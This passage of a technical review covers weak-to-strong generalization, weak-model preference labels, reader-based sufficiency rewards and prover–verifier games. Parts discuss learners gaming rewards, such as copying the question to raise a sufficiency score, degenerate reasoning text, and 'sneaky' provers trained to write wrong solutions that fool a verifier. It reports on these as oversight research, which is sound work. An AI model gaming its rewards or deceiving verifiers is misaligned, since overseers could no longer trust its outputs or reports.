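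The supervisor's accuracy does not determine how good the student will be. A supervisor at (2, 1) also has an error of 5, but it leaves the student at (2, 0) with an error of 4. If the truth lies off the axis by a squared distance of 2, the two students' errors become 3 and 6, and the second student is worse than its supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with the same figures and proves that no amount of unlabelled data can reveal in general which supervisor is better for a given student, so choosing between supervisors requires some correct labels.

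In this geometry, a student trained on correct labels ends up at the reachable point nearest the truth. No weak supervisor can produce a better student, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) cannot exceed 1.

Li and Cai identify an exception for students that shrink their predictions. Suppose the true value is 2 and strong weight decay makes the student predict half the value of its label. With a correct label of 2, it predicts 1, for a squared error of 1. With a wrong label of 3, it predicts 1.5, for a squared error of 0.25. The wrong label produces a smaller error here because it offsets some of the student's excessive regularisation, and reducing the weight decay would have done the same.

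### What early stopping does

The geometry above doesn't help a student that can represent its supervisor exactly, because the student's misfit falls to zero with enough training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies such students. The student and supervisor are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, so training changes only the second. The student has many more random features than the supervisor. It copies the supervisor if trained to convergence, but can perform much better than the supervisor if training stops early.

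Early stopping works because gradient descent learns some patterns faster than others. After time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern with learning rate λ. Suppose the truth has λ = 1 and the supervisor's error has λ = 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99.3 per cent of the truth and 4.9 per cent of the error. By t = 500, it has learned 99.3 per cent of the error as well. If the student learns the error faster than the truth, stopping early makes the student worse.

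Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could therefore produce a student with an error of 0.0075 at best. This limit does not cover students that start from a pretrained network. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shows that the student's error can fall in proportion to the square of the supervisor's.

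Other restraints can replace early stopping. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of weight decay. In its setting, the student's error can fall with more data at the best possible rate even when the supervisor's error does not fall at all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) removes the student's usual advantages. The student has the same capacity and training rule as the supervisor, with no penalty or early stopping, and is restrained only by the number of examples that the supervisor labels. In linear regression with fewer labels than parameters, the student can copy the supervisor only in the directions that those examples cover.

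### Preference labels from a 125M model

The experiments closest to reward supervision use a small model to choose between responses. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model, on part of a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then used it to label the remaining pairs of responses. They trained students of up to 13 billion parameters on either these labels or the original human ones, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or new responses from the student.

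A large reward model scored the students' answers to test prompts. Students trained on weak labels scored as well as those trained on human labels, and in some cases higher. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, the students trained on weak labels won about half the time.

The supervisor's size also made little difference. A 1.3B student did about equally well with labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, and in some cases it did better with OPT-125M's labels than with GPT-4's. GPT-4 worked from a prompt, while the other three had been trained on the human preferences, so its result shows the value of training on the task. OPT-125M was not a better supervisor than the two larger models with the same training, which suggests that weakness itself did not help.

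OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6 per cent of pairs. Tao and Li trained the 1.3B student separately on the pairs where it agreed and the pairs where it did not:

| Training labels | Agreement with human labels | Score from the large reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | – | 2.2 |
| All of OPT-125M's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Only those that match the human labels | 100% | 4.78 |
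| Only those that contradict them | 0% | 4.01 |

In the last row, the student improved a lot even though it learned the opposite of what people had chosen. Part of the reason is that the human labels are unreliable. The large reward model agreed with OPT-125M in 44.3 per cent of the cases where OPT-125M disagreed with them. The training procedure may explain more, because Tao and Li fine-tune each student before DPO to imitate the responses marked as preferred in its labels. The responses that OPT-125M rated above the human choice still scored 5.17 on average, far above the untrained student's answers, so imitating them could raise the student's score even if it learned nothing from the preferences.

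Noisy human labels also make the human baseline a poor stand-in for a strong supervisor. A small model trained on thousands of human choices may learn the general trend without learning individual annotators' mistakes. That would be a kind of regularisation, but it would happen when the supervisor is trained, not when the student is. The larger supervisors had similar results, which suggests that this effect does not require a small model.

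Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, obtained better results by trusting the supervisor selectively. Students trained on only the most confident 30 per cent of a weak model's labels beat students trained on all the human labels. Their full method keeps every pair and weights it by

2 · (σ(Δ) − 0.5)

where Δ is the difference between the weak model's scores for the two responses. A difference of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, and a difference of 0.2 gives 0.10. With human labels for 20 per cent of the data to train the weak model, the method outperformed ordinary DPO on all of them.

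These results come from single runs, and another reward model judged the students. They also suggest that it is better to use less of the weak model's uncertainty, whereas the regularisation claim implies that some of that uncertainty should help. Tao and Li found that a weak model is most reliable when one response is clearly better, so its confident labels are likely to be more accurate and more informative.

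### Reasoning traces with wrong answers

A weak model can also supply worked solutions for the student to imitate. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, took teachers that had already been through GRPO and had each write one solution to every problem in a mathematics dataset. They trained larger students on all the solutions, on those with correct final answers, or on those with wrong ones. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science:

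| Student and teacher | Before training | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, taught by 1.5B | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| 14B, taught by 7B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| 32B, taught by 14B | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Wrong solutions raised every student's score by at least 13 points, but correct ones always raised it more. According to the paper's text, wrong solutions beat the full set for the 7B student, but this is inconsistent with the paper's averages. Differences of a point or two mean little, since one benchmark has only 40 problems and each student answered each problem once. The three sets also differ in size, and in difficulty because a teacher gets harder problems wrong more often.

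When trained on a wrong solution, the students seem to learn how to work through a problem at length. The 7B student scored 71.2 on one mathematics benchmark with a 1.5B teacher that had learned to reason step by step, and 67.2 with a 32B teacher that had not, although the larger teacher was more accurate on some of the tests. A wrong final answer can follow many sound steps, and a student that can already do the mathematics can use the method without repeating the error.

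A teacher can be too weak to improve its student. When the 7B student imitated all the solutions of a 0.5B teacher, its score on the same benchmark fell from 60.2 to 52.0. Training on only the correct solutions raised it to 69.2, but selecting them required an answer key, which is a strong supervisor. Moving from a 1.5B to a 7B teacher raised a 32B student's score by 11.4 per cent, and moving to a 32B teacher added only 0.4 per cent. The student's score levels off as the teacher improves, whereas a regularising effect would make it fall.

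### Fixed labels and live rewards

In these experiments with preferences and solutions, the supervisor's output is fixed before the student starts training. If 39.4 per cent of OPT-125M's labels contradict human opinion, those same labels do so throughout training. Unlike a learner under GRPO, the student also cannot write new responses that exploit OPT-125M's mistakes.

Disagreement with the supervisor also works differently in reinforcement learning. A student that predicts labels can differ from its supervisor on some examples, and in Charikar and colleagues' theorem the gain comes from this misfit. A reinforcement learner instead tries to produce responses that the supervisor scores highly. The closest equivalent of misfit is a shortfall in reward, when the supervisor would have scored other responses higher. A KL penalty or early stopping can cause this shortfall, but the supervisor's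 errors alone cannot, because the learner is rewarded for fitting them.

The lesson about wrong solutions does not apply to reinforcement learning either. Even a teacher's wrong solution may show a student steps that it would rarely have written. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the responses itself, so when a weak supervisor wrongly accepts one, it strengthens a habit the student already has.

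Weak-to-strong training could still help reinforcement learning indirectly, by turning a weak reward model into a stronger one before the learner trains against it. The low PGR that Burns and colleagues found for reward modelling suggests that this is hard. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a case in which a strong reward model learns from a weak one's scores on samples drawn fresh at every step. Fresh scoring alone does not recreate the conditions of reinforcement learning, because these samples always come from the same distribution, whereas a reinforcement learner's samples change as it learns.

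Tao and Li's supervisor scores a response by how much more likely OPT-125M became to produce it after training on human preferences. It can score any text, so it could be used to compare two students directly. It would label pairs in advance for one student and score the other student's own responses throughout training. If the second student did worse at the same KL divergence from the starting model, the difference would measure how much performance is lost by letting a student find its supervisor's mistakes during training.

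## What a weak reader's correct answer shows

The sufficiency claim is that a weak reader's correct answer shows the text it read was sufficient. This claim is about what the learner writes or gathers, not about the learner. Caption rewards, memory rewards and prover–verifier training (in which a learner writes solutions for a weaker checker) all rely on some form of this inference. Their designers want informative text but can observe only whether the reader succeeded.

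### The inference and its premises

Suppose a reader that cannot see a photograph reads its caption and correctly answers that the photograph shows three dogs. To conclude that the caption was sufficient, we need four premises:

1. The reader did not already know the answer.
2. The reader did not guess it.
3. The text did not simply hand the reader the answer.
4. The reader used the text.

How much premise 3 matters depends on what the text is for. A caption should say that there are three dogs. A worked solution that says only "the answer is 5" also lets a reader answer correctly, but it leaves out the reasoning that the developer wanted.

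A reader can also use the text but supply part of the answer from memory. *Sufficient Context* (2024), which studies how models answer questions from retrieved documents, describes cases where a document fills a gap in the model's knowledge without containing the answer. For example, if the question is where a film's director was born, the document might name the director and the model might remember the birthplace.

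"Sufficient" has a strict sense and a practical one. In the strict sense, a text is sufficient if it fixes the answer, whether or not anyone can work the answer out. The statement of a mathematics problem is strictly sufficient for its own solution, and an encrypted report may be as sufficient as the original. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, formalise the practical sense. For a class V of predictors, the usable information that a text X carries about an answer Y is

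I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the lowest average uncertainty about the answer that any predictor in V can achieve without the text, and H(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with the text. In Shannon's classical theory, processing a text cannot add information to it. Here it can, because decrypting a report or writing out a proof makes the answer available to predictors that could not have reached it themselves.

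A correct answer is direct evidence only that the text was useful to that reader. We need the four premises to reach the strict sense, and a further premise to draw a conclusion about other readers.

### What successes and failures are worth

Suppose half of all texts are sufficient, and a reader answers correctly from 80 per cent of the sufficient texts and 35 per cent of the insufficient ones. With 100 texts of each kind, it gives 115 correct answers, of which 80, or about 70 per cent, come from sufficient texts. If it answers correctly from only 5 per cent of the insufficient texts, 80 of its 85 correct answers, or about 94 per cent, come from sufficient texts.

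| Correct on sufficient texts | Correct on insufficient texts | Chance of sufficiency after a correct answer | Chance of sufficiency after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35% | 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

The last row describes a weaker reader. Its correct answers are good evidence that a text is sufficient, but a failure lowers the chance of sufficiency only from 50 to 39 per cent, because this reader fails on 60 per cent of sufficient texts.

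The table also shows that a correct answer is more convincing when the reader rarely succeeds on insufficient texts, not when it is weak in general. Halving its success rate on sufficient texts, with everything else the same, lowers the probability that a correctly answered text is sufficient from 94 to 89 per cent. The case for a weak reader therefore assumes that models lose outside knowledge faster than reading ability as they get smaller, and a developer has to measure whether they do.

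The 35 per cent rate is realistic. In *Sufficient Context*, three models were tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, and each answered at least 35 per cent correctly when the documents were insufficient. Across the datasets, the rate ranged from 35 to 62 per cent, and the paper attributes most of this to what the models had learned in training. At 62 per cent, a correct answer would raise the chance that the documents were sufficient only from 50 to 56 per cent.

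Weak readers also often fail on sufficient texts. In *Machine-Interpretable Information* (Wang and Dou, 2026), Llama-3-8B answered 19 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly with no document and 59 per cent when given only the passages containing the evidence, so it failed on 41 per cent of texts chosen to be sufficient. The scoring required an exact match, however, and would have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. If we treat the no-document rate as the success rate on insufficient texts, and assume a text is equally likely to be sufficient or insufficient before the reader answers, then it is 76 per cent likely to be sufficient after a correct answer and 34 per cent likely after a wrong one.

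These figures also depend on what share of the texts is sufficient. Early in training, that share might be only one in ten. A text would then have a 47 per cent chance of being sufficient if the weaker reader in the table answered correctly.

The weaker reader answers correctly on 40 per cent of sufficient texts and 5 per cent of insufficient ones, against 80 and 35 per cent for the knowledgeable reader. Its correct answers are therefore better evidence that a text is sufficient. This makes it the better reader for selecting texts, since the selector can keep the successes and discard the failures. But GRPO training also lowers the probability of texts on which the reader failed. J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.35 for the weaker reader and 0.45 for the knowledgeable one, so by that measure the weaker reader would be the less informative supervisor.

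### Whether success carries over to stronger readers

A stronger version of the claim is that a text sufficient for a weak reader is sufficient for any stronger one. In the theory of usable information, this is nearly true by definition. If the stronger class of predictors includes every predictor in the weaker class, its uncertainty after reading the text cannot be higher. But the text may reduce its uncertainty by less, because that uncertainty was lower to begin with. Real models also aren't nested like this, so a 70B model may misinterpret a phrasing that a 1B model handles well.

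Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its final answer, from 12 models. The questions covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic section of a law school admissions test. They then gave a weaker model each problem with the opening of a trace, and had it continue from there and answer. They repeated this with longer and longer openings. Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy across these lengths, using only traces that had reached the correct answer.

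The main readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and the less capable Llama-3.2-1B. Roytburg and colleagues also tried stronger readers on some of the problems. On 151 mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B's unaided accuracy was 53 points higher than the average of the two weak readers. Yet the 12 models' traces ranked in nearly the same order with Llama-3.3-70B as with Phi-3-Mini, with a correlation of 0.92. Across all the stronger readers and subjects, the correlations with Phi-3-Mini ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. Models whose traces help weak readers therefore also tend to produce traces that help strong ones.

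Agreement about rankings is weaker than the claim, which concerns single texts. Suppose a weak reader succeeds on 60 of model A's 100 traces and 40 of model B's, and a strong reader succeeds on 80 and 70. Both readers rank A above B. But the strong reader fails on 20 of A's traces, and all 20 could be among the 60 on which the weak reader succeeded. The readers can therefore agree on the ranking even if a third of the weak reader's successes on A's traces don't carry over to the strong reader. Measuring the real figure would require comparing the two readers' results on each trace and counting how often the strong reader fails where the weak one succeeds.

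Whether a reader answers correctly also depends on how well it matches the model that wrote the text. Using Qwen2.5-14B as the reader instead of Phi-3-Mini raised transfer utility on the mathematics problems by 0.33 for traces from Qwen-based models and by 0.24 for the others. The Qwen-based models moved up two places in the ranking on average. A text can suit a reader because the reader and writer share a lineage, regardless of how much information the text contains.

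Roytburg and colleagues also gave the readers traces that had ended in a wrong answer. Using correctness as a proxy for sufficiency, we can roughly test whether a weaker reader's success is better evidence that a trace is sufficient. The last two columns below apply the earlier calculation to the readers' average accuracies, assuming that half of all traces are correct.

| Subject | Reader | Accuracy on correct traces | Accuracy on wrong traces | Chance the trace was correct after a right answer | Chance the trace was correct after a wrong answer |
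|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Phi-3-Mini | 0.530 | 0.185 | 74% | 37% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.361 | 0.068 | 84% | 41% |
| Science | Phi-3-Mini | 0.570 | 0.224 | 72% | 36% |
| Science | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.525 | 0.237 | 69% | 38% |
| Logic | Phi-3-Mini | 0.512 | 0.122 | 81% | 36% |
| Logic | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.439 | 0.121 | 78% | 39% |

In mathematics, a correct answer from the weaker reader is better evidence than one from the stronger reader. In science and logic it is slightly worse evidence, probably because those questions are multiple-choice and a weak reader can guess as well as a strong one. In all three subjects, a wrong answer from the weaker reader is less informative than one from the stronger reader. The figures probably overstate how informative both readers' answers are, since the reasoning models are more likely to have failed on hard problems, where the readers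 would also do worse with any trace.

### Controlling for what the reader already knows

The simplest control is to ask the reader the same questions without the text and subtract its closed-book accuracy. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 14 per cent of a set of real search-engine questions without searching, and the 7B version 21 per cent. The smaller model can recall fewer answers, as the argument for weak readers assumes, but it can still recall some.

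Subtracting a reader's accuracy without a text from its accuracy with the text understates the text's contribution when the reader already knows many answers. If the reader knows 20 per cent of the answers and the text supplies half of the rest, the reader's accuracy rises by 40 points to 60 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). Dividing the 40 points by the 80 per cent of answers the reader did not know gives 50 per cent, the share of unknown answers that the text supplied.

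Average accuracy also doesn't show which correct answers to trust. A reader that scores 25 per cent closed-book on four-option questions could be guessing every time, or it could be answering a quarter of the questions correctly every time and always getting the rest wrong. Asking each question four times with the options shuffled distinguishes the two, because a guesser gets all four right once in 256 attempts, while a reader with prior knowledge of the answer gets all four right every time. Repetition therefore removes most of the error from guessing, but the effect of prior knowledge persists, so the developer has to discard the questions it affects, as *CapRL* tries to do.

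Probabilities give a finer measure for a single question. If the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.25 without the text and 0.90 with it, the text has contributed log₂(0.90/0.25), or about 1.8 bits. If the probability without the text was already 0.85, the text has contributed less than 0.1 bits, even though the reader answers correctly in both cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that this quantity can be negative, when the reader would have done better to ignore the text.

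These controls work for measurement, but subtracting the closed-book score may have no effect in training. If all the responses in a GRPO group answer the same question, they have the same closed-book score, so subtracting it leaves their advantages unchanged. Similarly, Wang and Dou train a small network to translate compressed documents for a frozen reader, with a loss that includes the reader's score for the correct answer with the document minus its score without it. The score without the document is constant because the reader is frozen, so subtracting it does not change the direction in which the network learns. To affect training, a control must change which questions the developer uses or vary between responses to the same question.

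Cheng and colleagues use a control that does vary between responses. Their learner searches for documents and answers from them, so it acts as its own reader. After a search, they delete the retrieved documents, keep the learner's own reasoning, and have the learner answer again. If the answer changes, they count the original as having relied on the documents. A correct answer after a search then earns extra reward in proportion to

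d · (1 − b)

where d estimates this reliance and b estimates how likely the learner was to answer correctly without searching. Running both tests on every response would be expensive, so small classifiers predict the results from the learner's internal activations. The learner's knowledge changes during training, and so do its activations, which is why they refit the classifiers every 25 updates. For the 3B learner, a classifier for closed-book knowledge that they left unchanged was no better than chance by step 150. A frozen reader with a fixed set of questions would not have this problem.

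The deletion test can misjudge whether an answer came from the documents. If the learner has already copied the relevant fact into its reasoning, the answer may survive the deletion even though it came from the documents. The answer may also change only because a search with no results is unusual input for the learner. In a check that also deleted the retained reasoning or changed how the learner generated its answer, the verdicts matched the originals 93 to 96 per cent of the time.

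A separate test changed the fact in the documents that contained the answer. Among correct answers that followed a search, the untrained 3B model kept its original answer 6.9 per cent of the time and the trained learner 3.4 per cent, so both nearly always responded to the documents. But a model that follows an altered document might also have known the original answer, so this test supports premise 4 but not premise 1. Human judges found that the evidence supported only about 84 per cent of the trained learner's correct answers, even though the training rewarded reliance on evidence.

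### Controlling for stated answers

If a solution states its conclusion, a reader can copy it without following the argument. Deleting every match for the answer before the reader sees the text can prevent some copying, but it may damage the reasoning when the answer is a common number or word, and it misses answers worded differently.

Roytburg and colleagues tried to detect where each trace first gave its answer, then recalculated transfer utility using only the text before that point. The answer typically came after about 87 per cent of the text, but 10 to 16 per cent of traces gave it in the first half. The rankings of the 12 models before and after this correction correlated at 0.87 in mathematics, 0.61 in science and 0.92 in logic. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science, so some of its apparent clarity probably came from giving answers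 early.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues used a different control in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020). They were studying explanations of a model's outputs, and judged an explanation by whether it helped a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's output. An explanation "leaks" if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. They split the explanations into those that leak and those that do not, and in each group measured

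(accuracy with input and explanation) − (accuracy with input only)

They then took the unweighted average of the two results. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 40 points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The average over all 100 explanations is 33 points, but the adjusted score is 22.5. A model can no longer get a high score just by producing more leaking explanations. Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation often makes the output obvious.

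### Sufficiency of Reasoning as a measure and a reward

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn the sufficiency inference into a training reward. Their metric, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), starts with a question q and a reasoning trace t. They delete exact matches of the learner's final answer from the trace, which gives t′, and ask a reader to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it:

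SR(q, t) = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

Here ŷ is the reader's answer. The reader's prompt requires it to follow the trace exactly, add no outside knowledge and reply "no answer found" if it cannot answer. If the two answers agree, the question added nothing to what was in the trace.

Hiding the question is a strong control for prior knowledge, because a reader can hardly recall the answer to a question it has not seen. Hase and colleagues' leakage test adjusted for explanations that reveal the output without the input, whereas SR rewards traces that do this after the stated answer is removed. Peter Hase is an author of both papers, and the methods differ because an explanation of a decision should add to what the input already shows, while a reasoning trace should be complete enough to check.

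The formula compares the reader's two answers only with each other, not with the correct answer or the learner's. Taken literally, it would also give full marks to an empty trace if the reader replied "no answer found" both times. Vague traces scored close to zero, however, so either the code handles this case separately or the reader often solved the problem itself when it could see the question.

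Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem, rewarding only correct final answers. Average SR fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. Where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, SR usually rose too, but it fell in most tasks with smaller gains. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number-placing puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, a phrase copied from the instructions. On hard competition mathematics, however, training raised SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56.

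They tried two remedies. One was to train the learner on a few model solutions before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where SR had been near zero, it ended below 0.1 without any solutions, at about 0.45 to 0.5 with two or eight of them, and at about 0.75 with 512. The other was to add SR to the reward:

r = r(outcome) + α · SR

With α at 1, SR rose and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Limited resources prevented repeating this with several seeds.

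A learner could raise SR simply by copying the question into its reasoning, since the reader would then see the question both times. To check, Yu and colleagues scored the trained learners with a stricter version of SR that also deletes paraphrases of the question. The gains shrank but did not disappear, so copying explains at most part of them. They used the stricter version only for evaluation, so their results don't show how a learner would respond to a reward based on it.

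Yu and colleagues say the reader should be a very strong model that can follow sophisticated reasoning, which is the opposite of the view behind weak-reader rewards. The disagreement is partly about which outcome should be informative. If a strong reader succeeds on 98 per cent of sufficient traces and 35 per cent of insufficient ones, a failure lowers the chance that a trace is sufficient from 50 to 3 per cent. Yu and colleagues call SR permissive, because a trace can score well with steps missing, and they rely on its low scores, whereas a designer who chooses a weak reader relies more on the successes. SR also has less need for a weak reader because hiding the question already limits what a strong one can contribute from memory.

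They describe SR as essentially independent of which strong reader they use. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.97 between the scores from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Both are small OpenAI models that probably behave similarly in many ways, so the correlation is not evidence that a 1B reader or a much more capable one would give the same scores.

### Sufficient, correct, used and minimal

A trace can be sufficient for a reader to get an answer and still be wrong or lack sound reasoning. One learner trained with the SR reward had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. In its trace, it calculated that both possible patterns needed ten swaps, then concluded that the answer was −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". Three swaps are enough for that string. Another trace in the same set was one sentence telling Black to capture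 a particular stone in a game of Go. When a reader's reward depends on matching the known answer, wrong conclusions mostly get no reward, but errors in the earlier steps can still go unpenalised.

A weak reader may also be able to use a text without being able to check it. Roytburg and colleagues asked their weak readers whether complete traces were correct. On science questions, the readers' balanced accuracy was only 0.51 to 0.57, where chance is 0.5, although correct traces helped the same readers answer. In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini scored 0.79 on natural errors and 0.87 on errors inserted by another model. Weak readers can often recheck a calculation, but they may not know the facts needed to check a scientific claim.

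Nor does a sufficient trace show how the learner reached its answer. To test this, Yu and colleagues cut the learner's reasoning short after each token and measured the probability it then gave to its final answer. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is the average difference between these probabilities and the one after the full trace:

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where T is the number of tokens, pₖ is the probability after k of them and JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two distributions are. If CIR is zero, the learner was as sure of its answer at the start as at the end, and the reasoning made no difference. A trace can have high SR and low CIR if it is a clear explanation of an answer the learner had already settled on. The reverse can happen if the learner depends on shorthand that nobody else can follow.

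Outcome-only training lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, learners trained to answer without reasoning scored about five points higher on average than those that reasoned. On the other tasks, reasoning raised scores by about 18 points. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, but a reader that sees only the reasoning text cannot confirm that the learner used that reasoning.

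Finally, a sufficient text may contain far more than it needs. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies this precisely, using the access-control task described earlier. A set of features is sufficient if every request that shares them gets the same decision, and minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. For example, one rule blocks requests that use an outbound tool to send credentials to an untrusted domain. An explanation that cites the credentials, the domain and the tool is sufficient and minimal. If it also cites the user's role, it is still sufficient but no longer minimal.

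The padding in the earlier experiment came from a deliberately flawed supervisor. Here the supervisor made no errors, but the first reward put more weight on sufficiency and on including every relevant feature than on exactness. After 25 training steps, the reward had risen slightly, but the share of exactly minimal explanations had fallen from 58 to 33 per cent and the average number of surplus features had risen from 0.5 to 2.0.

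The reward formula explains why. For a request whose only minimal reason has three features, the exact answer scored 1.00. Adding an unneeded feature reduced the score to 0.76, while omitting a needed one reduced it to 0.47. An unsure learner could therefore expect more reward from citing any feature with more than about a 31 per cent chance of being needed. A corrected reward, which gave half its weight to exactness and penalised unneeded features, raised this threshold to nearly 50 per cent. In one run with the corrected reward, the learner cited fewer unneeded features, but the share of exact answers on held-out requests rose only from 53 to 56 per cent. In another run, the share fell to 6 per cent.

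Minimality can also fall sharply while sufficiency barely changes. A 4B model trained on 2,000 worked examples gave sufficient explanations 98 per cent of the time and minimal ones 92 per cent of the time on the policy it was trained on. On three new policies, 94 per cent of its explanations were still sufficient but only 48 per cent were minimal. A supervisor that checked only sufficiency would have detected only the four-point drop in sufficiency. A developer who wants short explanations therefore has to reward brevity separately, or test whether the reader still succeeds when parts of the text are removed.

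## What rewarding a weak reader's success does to outputs

A learner whose reward depends on a reader's success has to write for that reader, which could be a useful constraint. Suppose a learner can reach the right answer through either a clear argument or a convoluted one that happens to work. A reward for correct answers is the same for both, but if the reward depends on a reader that can follow only the clear argument, the convoluted one earns less reward. If clear arguments are also more often right on new problems, the reader's limits will discourage narrow solutions more than good ones, as the regularisation claim requires. But the learner may only adapt to one reader's habits, and then its outputs will work for no other reader. It therefore matters whether the outputs also work for readers not used in training, and how much accuracy the learner loses.

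### Prover–verifier games

Later training of this kind follows the approach in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The OpenAI team first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. People checking the solutions under time limits became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on questions the model could not reliably solve.

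To prevent this, they adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. The learner is a large model called the prover, and its supervisor is a small model called the verifier, which scores how likely a solution is to be correct. Ideally the verifier would accept all the prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write (soundness). Training approaches this in rounds:

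1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. Its examples come from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover trains with PPO and a small KL penalty. Its prompt makes it either "helpful", in which case it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky", in which case it should write wrong ones that convince the verifier.
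3. Both models return to their starting weights. The next verifier then learns from a set of examples that includes the latest attempts to fool its predecessor.

For each solution, let v be the verifier's score minus the average score of the batch for that problem and role. The reward is

R = v, if v > 0 and the solution suits the role
R = −v, if v > 0 and it does not
R = −1, if v ≤ 0

Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1.5. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 gives v values of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −2. If only the second solution is wrong, the rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The third solution is correct but no more convincing than average, so it earns less than the wrong one.

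Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put persuasiveness ahead of correctness. They also tried a reward that gave solutions the verifier's score if they suited their role and a fixed penalty if they did not. Under that reward, helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles. The researchers suspect the verifier could then tell the two apart by style without checking the mathematics.

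The verifier was weak only in size. In the main experiments it was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute, but it read the whole solution and learned from known answers in every round. The prover's reward also used the known answers, so the verifier added a constraint to a strong training signal.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. To test whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues paid 75 of them to judge solutions, allowing 45 seconds for each. They excluded four who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. People's accuracy and speed improved from round to round. By the end, they could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover now solved many more problems.

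Training against the verifier preserved the model's initial clarity but did not raise it. It also lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60 per cent with the verifier and 80 per cent when only correctness was rewarded.

If correct answers are the reference reward, a 20-point loss is the opposite of regularisation. The verifier may have helped if the developer wants correct answers that people can check in 45 seconds, but some of its effect may come from limiting how far the prover moved from its starting point. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only run at an earlier, less accurate but more legible checkpoint, though they knew of no principled way to choose one.

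### How large the gap should be

Verifiers of intermediate size gave the best results, as would be expected if the verifier acts as a regulariser. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's text degenerated. In one sample answer to a problem about ages, the prover wrote repeatedly that it would introduce some useful notation, then gave the result in dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds.

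The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence is weak at both ends of the range. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the verifier with a thousandth of the compute, and they say that poor settings may explain the failures at other sizes. Their human results for the equal-sized verifier come from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired.

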